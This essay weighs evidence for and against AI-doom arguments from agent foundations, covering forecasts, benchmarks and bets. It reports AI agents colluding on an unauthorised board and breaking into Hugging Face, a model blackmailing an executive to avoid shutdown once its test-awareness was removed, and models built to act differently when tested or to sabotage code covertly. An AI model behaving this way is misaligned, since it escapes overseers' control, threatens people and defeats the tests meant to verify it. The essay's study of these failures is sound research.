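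One commenter on RobertM's post gave the deferral reply again, arguing that an AI needs coherence to plan and carry out long, complicated projects, whatever present systems are like. That coherence may come from larger models, extra software around them or an entirely different design, and the argument doesn't depend on how or when it comes. The commenter wrote that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" had better be good at pursuing long-term goals if it is to get anything done. This is plausible, but it implies nothing about the models companies will build next, so a later rise in their coherence wouldn't be evidence for it.

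### Whether the theorems require coherence

Philosophers can examine one part of the case for coherence without testing any AI. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, takes apart the argument that advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility. According to a well-known theorem, an agent will do so if its preferences satisfy four conditions:

- **Completeness.** It can compare any two options.
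- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a good enough chance of X rather than Z, but not for a poor enough one.
- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting Z instead.

The argument's next two steps are that an agent which violates a condition will accept trades that leave it certain to lose, like the woman who paid 30p to get her tea back, and that a capable AI won't let this happen. Bales rejects both. Nobody has found a sure loss for an agent that violates continuity. The closest example is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a risk however small the risk becomes, which is odd but not a guaranteed loss. A capable AI may also leave some violations uncorrected, because correcting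 them takes effort and only helps if somebody is able and willing to exploit them. Company boards decide by majority vote, so a board can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, yet many boards do well in competitive markets.

His remaining, more basic objection is that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some set of values. Perhaps the woman wanted cocoa at noon, coffee at one o'clock and tea at two, in which case she got what she wanted. The theorem therefore predicts nothing until someone limits what the agent can value. Wentworth did that for his bacteria by assigning values only to metabolites, which is why biologists could find cells that broke his rule.

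Bales thinks a weaker claim may still hold. Making AI capable should push it towards maximising expected utility, at least roughly, and especially in situations it often meets or where others could exploit it. To conclude that such an AI will seek resources, one also needs to know what kind of goals it will have. Bales suggests that research on present AI techniques might help with this, provided that advanced AI is built with recognisable descendants of those techniques.

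## Are language models the wrong kind of system?

Bales's suggestion depends on advanced AI being a recognisable descendant of present techniques. Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, thought this was not a safe assumption. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), he argued that warnings about extinction concern systems that plan as humans do, but with far more processing power and different values, and not everything people call AI. Nobody would study the computer-controlled opponents in a shooting game from 2000 to learn how a language model works, although people call both AI. He thought studying language models to learn about AGI might be the same mistake.

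Altair later said much the same about existing models. But Ruthenis also predicted that language models would never do certain things, so evidence can count against his version of the deferral reply.

### Safe because they are limited

Ruthenis starts from humans, the only generally intelligent systems we know. Cleverer people tend to be better at reaching their goals and at deceiving others, and groups with slightly different values have often tried to wipe each other out. He fears that a much more capable mind would treat all of us that way. One commenter objected that people also tend to care about each other and haven't destroyed the world, so one could draw the opposite conclusion from humans.

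By 2023, optimists who had studied how neural networks learn were arguing that language models contain no hidden planner. If one began to form, they said, it would need circuits that work out what the trainers want in order to deceive them, and training would replace those with simpler circuits that just do what the trainers want. Ruthenis agreed, but he concluded that a system without a hidden planner can't be generally intelligent, not that AGI will be harmless. He thinks scheming takes the same ability as original research, and that language models are both safe and limited because they lack it.

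So companies trying to remove the limits will remove the safety as well. Ruthenis imagined an optimist who correctly concludes that language models are safe, then makes a small change that gives them the missing ability. The optimist keeps thinking of the result as a language model, and therefore safe, until it takes over.

Part of this argument is circular. Ruthenis wrote that evidence of language models' harmlessness shows that "they lie outside the reference class of human-like systems". If being harmless is enough to put a system outside the class, no harmless system can count against the warnings. He avoids this only by linking danger to whether an AI can do original research on its own, which outsiders can check separately. Soares named no threshold for the sharp left turn, but Ruthenis described one when a reader pressed him.

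### What Ruthenis staked on it

He wrote that language models made a thousand times bigger would not "grow agency or end the world", or invent whole new fields of science on their own. In the comments he explained that he meant models trained as they were in 2023, with a thousand times as many parameters and no "particularly clever scaffolding or tweaks". Scaffolding is ordinary software around a model that may give it tools, keep notes for it or feed its output back to it.

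A reader suggested to Ruthenis that anyone who agreed with him should want companies to sell as many language models as possible, because safe products would draw money away from dangerous research. Ruthenis agreed with nearly all of this. "Scale is safe, and should be encouraged," he wrote, and he wanted governments to discourage research into new designs rather than scaling. This advice was dangerous if he was wrong about language models.

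In the test he described, an AI writing a piece of software runs into an unsolved mathematical problem. It notices the problem instead of making up an answer, works out new theory, deals with the smaller problems that come up on the way, and finishes with software about as good as a human programmer would have written. To pass, AIs would have to do this often, in most fields and with little help. They would also have to resemble the systems of 2023 and still be safe in the way those were.

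The condition about safety may look like an extra escape route, but it follows from his claim that ability and danger go together:

| Does original research alone | Schemes against people | Consequence for Ruthenis's view |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | This is what he expected of language models |
| Yes | Yes | Ability and danger still go together, but if the system is a language model, he was wrong about its limits |
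| Yes | No | Ability and danger can come apart |
| No | Yes | A limited system isn't necessarily safe |

He admitted he was unhappy to offer only such a demanding test. Another commenter thought weaker evidence should already count. Suppose people feared an alien invasion, and scientists caught an animal from the aliens' planet that was as clever as a chimpanzee and trained it to summarise novels and follow instructions. That would be mildly reassuring. The commenter thought language models were evidence of about 1.5 to 1 or 2 to 1 that AI can greatly speed up science without dangerous planning, which would move someone from 50% to 60% or 67%.

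Ruthenis answered with the example of a tribe that adopts a puppy from a nearby city. The tribe can't learn from the puppy's love whether the city's ruler plans to clear them off their land. The commenter agreed that a puppy would show little, but pointed out that language models do impressive intellectual work and still do what people ask. This seems right. The more a system can do, the more its behaviour should count as evidence, and a jump from no evidence to full evidence at the threshold would need some special reason.

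### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, made the most useful objections to the essay. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and runs its network once for each token. Ruthenis's claim is mainly about what happens within one run. Greenblatt suggested that a model might plan well by writing out its reasoning even if it can't plan much within a run, as someone who can't multiply two four-digit numbers in their head can do it on paper.

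He thought there was about a 15% chance that AI will be able to automate research and development while its single runs are still this weak. In that case, people could read its plans, and most stories about secret scheming would not apply unless the model hid messages in its text. Another commenter thought 15% was much too low, because companies have reasons to prefer networks that do little in each run and more in writing.

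Ruthenis replied that an AI able to automate all research but unable to plan towards outcomes made no sense to him, but he granted that scaffolding might turn a language model into an agent. He guessed that this would take so much computing power that somebody would invent a better design first, but said he would not be "totally flabbergasted" if a clever version worked. Greenblatt answered that in his example the whole agent would be able to plan, though no single run could.

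Greenblatt also thought "nearly no data" was an exaggeration. He would have accepted the weaker claim that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is not much evidence about more powerful systems. But he expected careful experiments on current models to produce significant data, especially when researchers deliberately create an example of the problem they want to study. Ruthenis conceded that he might have chosen the title partly as clickbait. He agreed that present models show something about how rewards and training shape a system, but still held that their computations need not include everything in an AGI's thinking.

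One reader pointed out that people who studied image-recognition networks around 2010 made discoveries that later helped to produce language models. Ruthenis answered that researchers learned from those networks how to train and inspect neural networks, but not what a language model would compute. By that standard, we can still learn from today's models how training gives a system goals it wasn't meant to have, which is one of the main things the worried side wants to know.

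### The forecasts of 2025

In early 2025, Ruthenis published a fuller set of predictions in *A Bear Case*. He expected that none of the known ways of improving AI would lead to AGI, and he thought elaborate scaffolds had achieved almost nothing. His prediction now covered using rewards to train models to reason at length, which companies had begun doing since his first essay. So he could no longer answer an impressive result from a reasoning model by saying he had only meant plain language models.

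He predicted that reward training would make models reliable at particular kinds of task, mostly those with answers that are easy to check, and that they would fail elsewhere. He thought language models were still about as bad at staying on course through a long project as GPT-3.5 had been. He expected reports of AI making discoveries on its own to turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. He also expected that somebody would then find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, which might be only "a slight tweak", and that by default everyone would die within a year.

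Ruthenis said that his model might be wrong and that he had nagging doubts about whether he was resisting the evidence. He didn't expect AI to "solve" mathematics, but said that if it did, that might overturn his other predictions, and he would not know how to estimate the consequences.

A reader complained that Ruthenis would change his mind only when language models were already AGI. Another defended him by pointing out that researchers had repeatedly chosen tests, such as chess, that turned out not to need general intelligence. The only tests left were therefore close to AGI. If so, we may get little warning before AGI arrives.

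### The record up to October 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ruthenis had said largely met his expectations. A little over a year after that model's release, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and found a horizon of at least 16 hours (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026).

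METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Ruthenis objected that METR's tasks come in tidier settings than real work, which is a good reason not to expect a model with a 16-hour horizon to replace an employee for two days. But the tasks were equally tidy for the earlier model, so tidiness can't explain a sixteenfold increase in horizon. Ruthenis's claim that models had made almost no progress at staying on course now looks wrong, at least for tasks of this kind.

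The results in mathematics are harder to judge. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult math problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Ruthenis had mostly expected AI to beat it by the end of 2025. In July 2025, Epoch added a harder tier, on which the best score was then about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that Epoch now considers the tier saturated. A computer can check the answers to these problems, so this is the kind of success Ruthenis allowed for.

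On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it has not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI says that the results without such proofs could contain errors, and outside mathematicians have had little time to check them. This is much closer to solving mathematics than anything that existed when Ruthenis wrote, though it is still some way off, and he never defined the phrase.

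The manuscripts do not meet his 2023 test either. He argued that people do most of the work in such discoveries. He wrote that trillions of tireless readers could find important proofs in random text, and the credit would belong to the readers. To judge the manuscripts by his standard, we would need to know who chose the problems, how many attempts failed and who discarded the failures. His test also requires success in most fields, including those where nobody can check an answer by computer.

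People who share his outlook have since adjusted it. In June 2026 one writer, who thinks language models may always be bad at certain crucial things, regretted having called this a "plateau". The writer pointed out that chess programs also keep improving and aren't going to take over the world. In a more recent exchange, a sceptic thought that language models' long-term planning would reach its limit at about the level needed to cause a major disaster, such as a huge cult led by an AI. A reader replied by citing a result OpenAI had claimed on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It had apparently required keeping thousands of agents on course at once.

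### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident is the hardest to reconcile with Ruthenis's forecasts. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents that were not supposed to have contact with each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). METR found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

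Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that two researchers from METR and one from Redwood did the investigation over six days spanning July and August. Each would have had to read nearly 4,000 messages and files a day to cover them all. Contraptions, another newsletter, describes the evidence as too much for the human investigators. The finding about motive is probably the best available, but it may not hold for every agent.

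One of the investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. Contraptions describes a wider dispute between people who see the beginnings of a machine society and people who see an ordinary security failure, with badly isolated software and exposed credentials. Both could be partly right, since poor security explains how the agents got out but not why hundreds of them used the opening in this way.

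### Whether the theory now covers these systems

One conclusion is that researchers can no longer dismiss language models as the wrong kind of system. Ruthenis said in 2025 that known methods would not produce broad agents. Agents built with those methods have now organised themselves and taken steps that nobody had approved. If agent foundations covers these agents, their good behaviour must count as evidence as well as their bad behaviour. That would include the roughly 500 agents that did not join the attack, although some may never have had the chance.

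A defender can answer that these systems differ from those of 2023 because companies have trained them heavily by reward, given them tools and run them in large groups. Nobody has tested a plain language model a thousand times bigger than those of 2023, so that prediction has not been refuted. On this account the incident even supports Ruthenis, who warned that a change to the design could remove the safety without anyone noticing.

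But this defence conflicts with his 2025 essay, where he treated reward training and scaffolding as parts of the current approach and expected little from them. He also never said which change would make a model a new kind of system, so a defender can wait to see how a model behaves before deciding whether it is one.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten have debated a more definite candidate for the missing feature, continual learning. One argued that reward training had already made language models more than imitators of text, and that learning continuously, as people do, was mostly a matter of practicality and cost. Another replied that a system has to learn continuously from the start, and that no amount of reward training can turn an imitator into one that does. If continual learning is the missing feature, outsiders can check whether a system has it. But the July agents lack it, so a defender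 who uses this condition can't count the attack as evidence for the theory.

Another way to keep the scope condition is to distinguish a real general intelligence from an approximation of one. In an online exchange, one participant suggested that the results of agent foundations would predict how a real one behaves in every context, but how an approximation behaves only in some. The participant also accepted that a language model might automate AI research and eventually lead to human extinction without ever being a real AGI. That gives up Ruthenis's reassuring claim that limited systems are safe.

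The participant also suggested some observable differences. An approximation should have more uneven skills than a real agent and need far more computing power. Its time horizon might also keep growing at a steady exponential rate, while a real agent's growth rate should increase. METR's January figures give a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024, so growth did speed up. But the UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, found a doubling time of a little over four months on a stricter version of the measure, which requires the model to succeed 80% of the time. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and METR needs longer tasks before anyone can tell whether growth is still accelerating.

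### Agents that want a good score

A simpler explanation is that the agents were trying to succeed at their task. A reader of Astral Codex Ten agreed with a description of the incident as an AI "pursuing task-success-based goals in unintended ways". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the investigator's Planned Obsolescence post suggested that agents trying very hard to finish a task may find it useful to communicate, hide information or influence whoever judges them. This explanation fits METR's finding about the scorer better than either a machine society or a long-term plan against humanity.

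The attack still supports part of the theory. Instrumental convergence doesn't require a grand goal, and these agents sought information and access they hadn't been given, because it would help them achieve an ordinary goal. This should have surprised anyone who thought that language models could only imitate people. The attack is much weaker evidence that an AI will develop one consistent set of goals that outlasts its current task. Stronger evidence would be agents that carried on after they had understood the scorer, or that pursued the same private aim in several unrelated jobs.

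Researchers could also repeat the evaluation inside a properly sealed copy and tell the agents beforehand exactly how the scorer works. If the agents tried to get out only to learn this, far fewer should try. If just as many try, METR's explanation is probably incomplete. This would be the kind of experiment Greenblatt had in mind, and it doesn't require a superintelligence.

The incident also fits Greenblatt's picture better than Ruthenis's because the agents in July wrote down enough of their reasoning for outsiders to study their motives afterwards. Greenblatt thought something like this might happen, while Ruthenis imagined a schemer that gives no sign of what it is doing. The agents may not have written down everything, though. In the 2023 discussion, one commenter expected companies to reward models for how their written reasoning looks, which would teach them to leave out whatever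 the trainers dislike. If companies do that, the record of a similar attack could look innocent to later investigators.

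## Observations that would count against the theory

The dispute over the Hugging Face agents would be easier to settle if both sides had said beforehand which observations would count against their views. A single test would not be enough for agent foundations, because the theory makes at least four claims about powerful AI, and some could be false while others are true.

| Claim | System that would test it | Evidence against | Evidence for | Has a defender accepted the test? |
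|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable systems become more coherent | A series of ever more capable agents that spend money or computing time on long tasks | The more capable agents waste as much in circular trades as the weaker ones | Waste falls, and aims stay the same where nobody trained for this | Only for bacteria (Wentworth) |
| Agents seek resources and their own survival whatever their goals | Agents that plan, know that people may switch them off and can do something about it | Agents with many different goals pass up resources that would help them | Most take the resources, whatever their goal | Partly: Yudkowsky excused game programs but set no level of ability |
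| Trained goals fail to carry over when abilities grow | An AI that keeps improving after its developers stop training it | It stays well behaved on tasks unlike its training | It becomes abler and its good behaviour breaks down | Partly: Byrnes described the system, but Soares named no threshold |
| Nobody can see the failure beforehand | A series of models that researchers examine before release | Researchers study a weak model and correctly predict how a stronger one will fail | A serious failure follows clean results on every test | No, though Yudkowsky grants that researchers may foresee some problems |

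Persistent waste in capable agents would count against the claim about coherence, because the theory implies that they should get rid of it. Falling waste would tell us less. It would be weak evidence for the claim, because companies train agents to save money and nearly everyone expects this to work, whatever they think of expected utility. Hägele and colleagues did not measure waste of this kind.

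To test the claim that agents will seek resources whatever their goals, researchers could train many copies of one model for different harmless goals, such as cataloguing beetles or shortening bus routes. They could then give each copy the same chance to take computing time it hasn't been granted. If only the copies trained on competitive tasks take it, resource-seeking looks like a habit from training rather than a consequence of having a goal. The attack on Hugging Face can't settle this, because the agents involved were all taking the same kind of test. Researchers should also use models whose developers didn't train them on the behaviour being tested, because a model that has practised accepting shutdown provides little evidence by accepting it.

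Some versions of the claim about trained goals have already failed. In a discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a defender agreed that critics can fairly attack any argument for doom that predicted obvious sociopathy in every AI the size of Claude. Soares made no such prediction, so its failure doesn't count against his version.

The claim that nobody can see the failure beforehand protects the other three claims from counterevidence, because if it is true, the absence of failures so far is not reassuring. But anyone who makes this claim should be uneasy about citing laboratory blackmail or the Hugging Face attack as warnings.

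### The strawberry task

Yudkowsky has long used an imaginary task that combines several of these claims. As Soares describes it, an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cells but not the molecules, on a plate and then do nothing else. Only a very capable AI could copy a strawberry cell by cell. If the AI does that and not something else, its developers have managed to direct it. If it then stops, it is probably corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or switch it off.

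Instrumental convergence could make it hard to get even an AI with a very modest goal to stop. An AI that cared only about having two identical strawberries would have reasons to keep checking them with better instruments, and to prevent anyone from moving the plate.

Critics have called the strawberry task unnatural. One pointed out that about 155,000 people die every day and that an AI that cared about human life wouldn't want to stand by after making its strawberries, so failing the task wouldn't show that an AI has bad goals. Another asked what "nothing else" allows, since making a strawberry requires moving many things. A defender answered that people could put the equipment in a room or a football stadium and have the AI leave the rest of the world alone. The defender also thought the task was about as hard as the drastic actions that MIRI's leaders have hoped a first powerful AI might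 take to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one.

An AI passing the test would be strong evidence against the claim about trained goals. It would also count against instrumental convergence if nobody had specially trained the AI to stop. But the test needs an AI with far better biotechnology than anyone has now. Soares uses the task to explain what is hard about alignment, not as a condition for changing his mind.

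Researchers could run a rough version of this test today. They could give software agents bounded jobs of increasing difficulty, with more access than each job needs, and record anything the agents do beyond the job. If the extra actions stay rare as the jobs get harder, that is modest evidence against Soares's theory, but if they become common just as the agents become able to do the hardest jobs, that is modest evidence for it.

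### What people have said would change their minds

Several people on both sides have committed themselves to something:

| Who | What would count against their view | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | Biologists look for the use of wasteful cycles in cells and find none | Mixed evidence, and nobody has agreed how long to look |
| Nate Soares | A technical understanding of intelligence, or certain levels of ability reached without a sharp left turn | He did not name the levels |
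| Thane Ruthenis | AI "solves" mathematics | Nearer than when he wrote, but he did not define "solves" |
| A commenter answering Boaz Barak | Almost no failures on safety tests, and no lies, deleted codebases or users driven to psychosis | Not met |
| Quintin Pope, a critic | One of eleven advances in ability badly damages one of eight alignment techniques | Anyone can check the 88 pairs |

Soares thinks it silly to ask for provable guarantees of safety, and he follows Yudkowsky in calling an AI "safe" if it has less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also rejects the argument that even a tiny risk would justify the work. So evidence that the risk is small would refute him, even if it didn't show that the risk is zero.

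One commenter in an online discussion proposed a much bolder test, saying they would put the chance of doom below 1% if an AI could write non-trivial papers in physics and mathematics and we weren't all dead six months later. Others answered that "non-trivial" was too loose a term, and that surviving six months would rule out only the fastest disasters. When somebody pointed to a paper written by an AI, the commenter rejected it because it was not about mathematics or physics and had involved too much help. If the manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 are the first to qualify, the six months will end in April 2027.

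Another participant couldn't think of any single experiment that would bring their probability of doom below 1%, unless it was very dangerous or the good result seemed absurd. This makes sense, because moving someone from 50% to 1% takes a result 99 times as likely if there is no doom as if there is. Even a result that was certain without doom would need a chance of about 1% or less with it, and few people who expect doom think any early good news is that unlikely. Moving someone from 50% to 40% takes a result only 1.5 times as likely without doom as with it, so critics would probably get more useful answers by asking for a result of that kind.

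### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky did once agree on numbers and a date with an opponent, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. In November 2021 they argued about how suddenly AI would advance and looked for a question they disagreed on. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the best school pupils attempt six very hard problems.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal in any contest from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

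In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced gold-medal scores at the International Math Olympiad. Google's model solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit and earned 35 of 42 points, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The Olympiad's coordinators marked its answers by the same criteria as the students'. People had argued about whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market, quotes Christiano's hope that the bet would depend on an AI built before the contest. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

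Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so he gained one bit of credit, in Christiano's terms. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have gained about an eighth of a bit, because 92% is only slightly more than 84%. Christiano first suggested that an observer who had trusted both equally might now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, but then agreed that this was too strong, since neither of them had thought about the question for long.

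The medals are also weaker evidence of progress than they seem. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved.

Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of very powerful AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He did not think it had much to do with "deep facts about intelligence", partly because he and Yudkowsky were both hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. This seems right, because a model can prove theorems whether or not it has goals of its own, and the bet did not cover what the model would do with its skill. The result is still slight evidence for the sharp left turn, since it makes a sudden takeoff more likely.

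Yudkowsky and Christiano also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could take the bigger risk, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled before "the end of days". Yudkowsky had named some events he thought likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling in four years before the world ends. In the comments under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a bet on four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until just before the world ended, when the winnings would be of little use to him. Publishing probabilities avoids this problem because nobody has to collect winnings.

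### Why two models can look the same from outside

A good record on tests is ambiguous, and no bet can remove the ambiguity. One model may behave well because it shares its developers' goals, and another because it expects to be watched. The two will behave the same way in every test that the second model recognises as a test.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) shows formally that if a model can recognise tests, no finite set of behavioural tests can establish its real aims. To show that such a model can exist, the researchers altered the open model Llama-3 to follow one policy when it saw signs of a test and another when it did not. Standard tests could not distinguish it from an aligned model.

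The result is about certainty, though, and behaviour can still change the probabilities if a model sometimes mistakes a test for real use. Such mistakes still seem possible. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance, but the best of them did worse than a simple human baseline. Future models may stop making this mistake, because larger models seem to be better at recognising tests. One outside evaluator has already declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

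A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) attributes some bad behaviour in tests to models trying to please the researchers. If so, blackmail in a staged test can make a model look worse than it is as easily as a refusal can make it look better.

### What researchers can see inside a model

A model that has the goal of behaving well should differ internally from one that behaves well only as a precaution. If researchers could find and remove a model's internal representation that it might be in a test, the first model would keep behaving well, but the second might not.

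Researchers can partly detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models with a probe, a simple formula that reads one property from a network's internal values. At the best layer of each model, the probe ranked a test question as more test-like than a real user's message more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's written answers contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the models were hardly more likely to mention one on the prompts where the probe was most confident. Reading a model's written reasoning therefore isn't enough to detect the suspicion. The probe may also be responding to the style of benchmark questions rather than to a belief that someone is watching.

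Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an attempt to remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested. The researchers found a set of internal patterns, each linked to a word the model might say later, and called it the J-space. They examined it in an old blackmail scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The unmodified model never threatens blackmail in this scenario, but before it wrote anything, its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers switched off the patterns connected with being in a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

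This kind of experiment could distinguish between the two models, and here the result suggests that the good behaviour depended partly on suspicion. It does not show that Sonnet 4.5 was waiting for a chance to do harm. Switching off parts of a network can also damage its judgement, so the important comparison is with switching off the same number of unrelated patterns.

How much we learn from such an experiment depends on how reliably the tool removes the model's suspicion. Suppose, with invented figures, that we think a model is equally likely to be well-meaning or merely careful, and that without suspicion a well-meaning model behaves well 95% of the time and a careful one 40%. One good result then raises the probability that the model is well-meaning from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40) ≈ 70%. If the tool works only half the time, and a careful model that is still suspicious behaves well 99%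 of the time, the same result raises the probability to only about 58%.

The J-space also revealed a hidden goal. Researchers had trained a model to write subtly sabotaged code, and its J-space contained the words "secretly" and "fraud" on ordinary requests, even when its output looked unremarkable. The researchers knew what they were looking for, though, and an auditor who doesn't know whether a model has a hidden goal has a harder job.

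*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the method approximate and incomplete. Each pattern stands for a single token, though many important ideas need several, and readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside the model. But when the researchers deleted its contents, the model's ability to do multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. If that holds for stronger models, an elaborate plan to deceive people would probably have to pass through the part that researchers can partly read.

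Training could make this kind of evidence unreliable. The researchers trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" appeared in its J-space. That is good news if the words reflect a real change in the model's motives, but a company that trained its models until alarming words disappeared might only teach them to plan in some other form. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey, reports that probes for lying are reasonably accurate but less reliable against sophisticated deception and models trained to evade them.

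Lie detectors would also miss the kind of model that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Such a model is sincerely helpful until it has better options, so it has no secret to detect. To tell it from an aligned model, researchers would have to read its goals and work out what it would do with those options. Agent foundations was supposed to provide a precise definition of a goal, among other things, so this may be where the theory is most useful to experimenters.

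### What would refute the optimists

Barnett and colleagues complained that the side worried about AI has no standard argument to answer and no single unifying text. A defender of that side complained in another discussion that people who expect AI to go well seldom set out long arguments with explicit premises, so there is less for anyone to attack. In a comment under *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, 1a3orn asked people worried about AI for surprising, falsifiable predictions other than "we're all going to die". It is fair to ask optimists for surprising predictions too.

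The optimists' case depends largely on two claims, one of which is that problems will appear while AI is still weak enough for people to correct. The strongest evidence against this claim would be a serious failure, outside the laboratory, by a model that had passed every test and every examination of its internals. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment is a mild warning, because the ordinary test showed no blackmail. But researchers found the problem by looking inside the model, and nobody was hurt, which is roughly what optimists said would happen.

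The other claim is that corrections last. This would be in doubt if developers trained a fault out of one model and it kept returning in more capable ones, particularly if it became harder to detect each time. One return would be weak evidence, since engineers often need several attempts. Optimists should therefore say how many generations of models they would allow for a lasting fix, because otherwise they can always promise one in the next generation.

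Optimists and pessimists also need to say whether they expect the rate of incidents or the total number to fall. Suppose each new generation of agents misbehaves half as often per hour of work, but companies use it for ten times as many hours. The number of incidents then rises fivefold, so an optimist can cite the falling rate and a pessimist the rising number, and neither learns whose theory is better. For ordinary faults, the rate is the fairer measure of whether corrections work. If a single failure could be impossible to recover from, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one such failure, which can rise while the rate falls.

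Pope's list is a good model for such commitments, although it covers only advances that AI had already made by 2023. An optimist could update it by adding large groups of agents and learning after release, and name the techniques that should still work in those cases.
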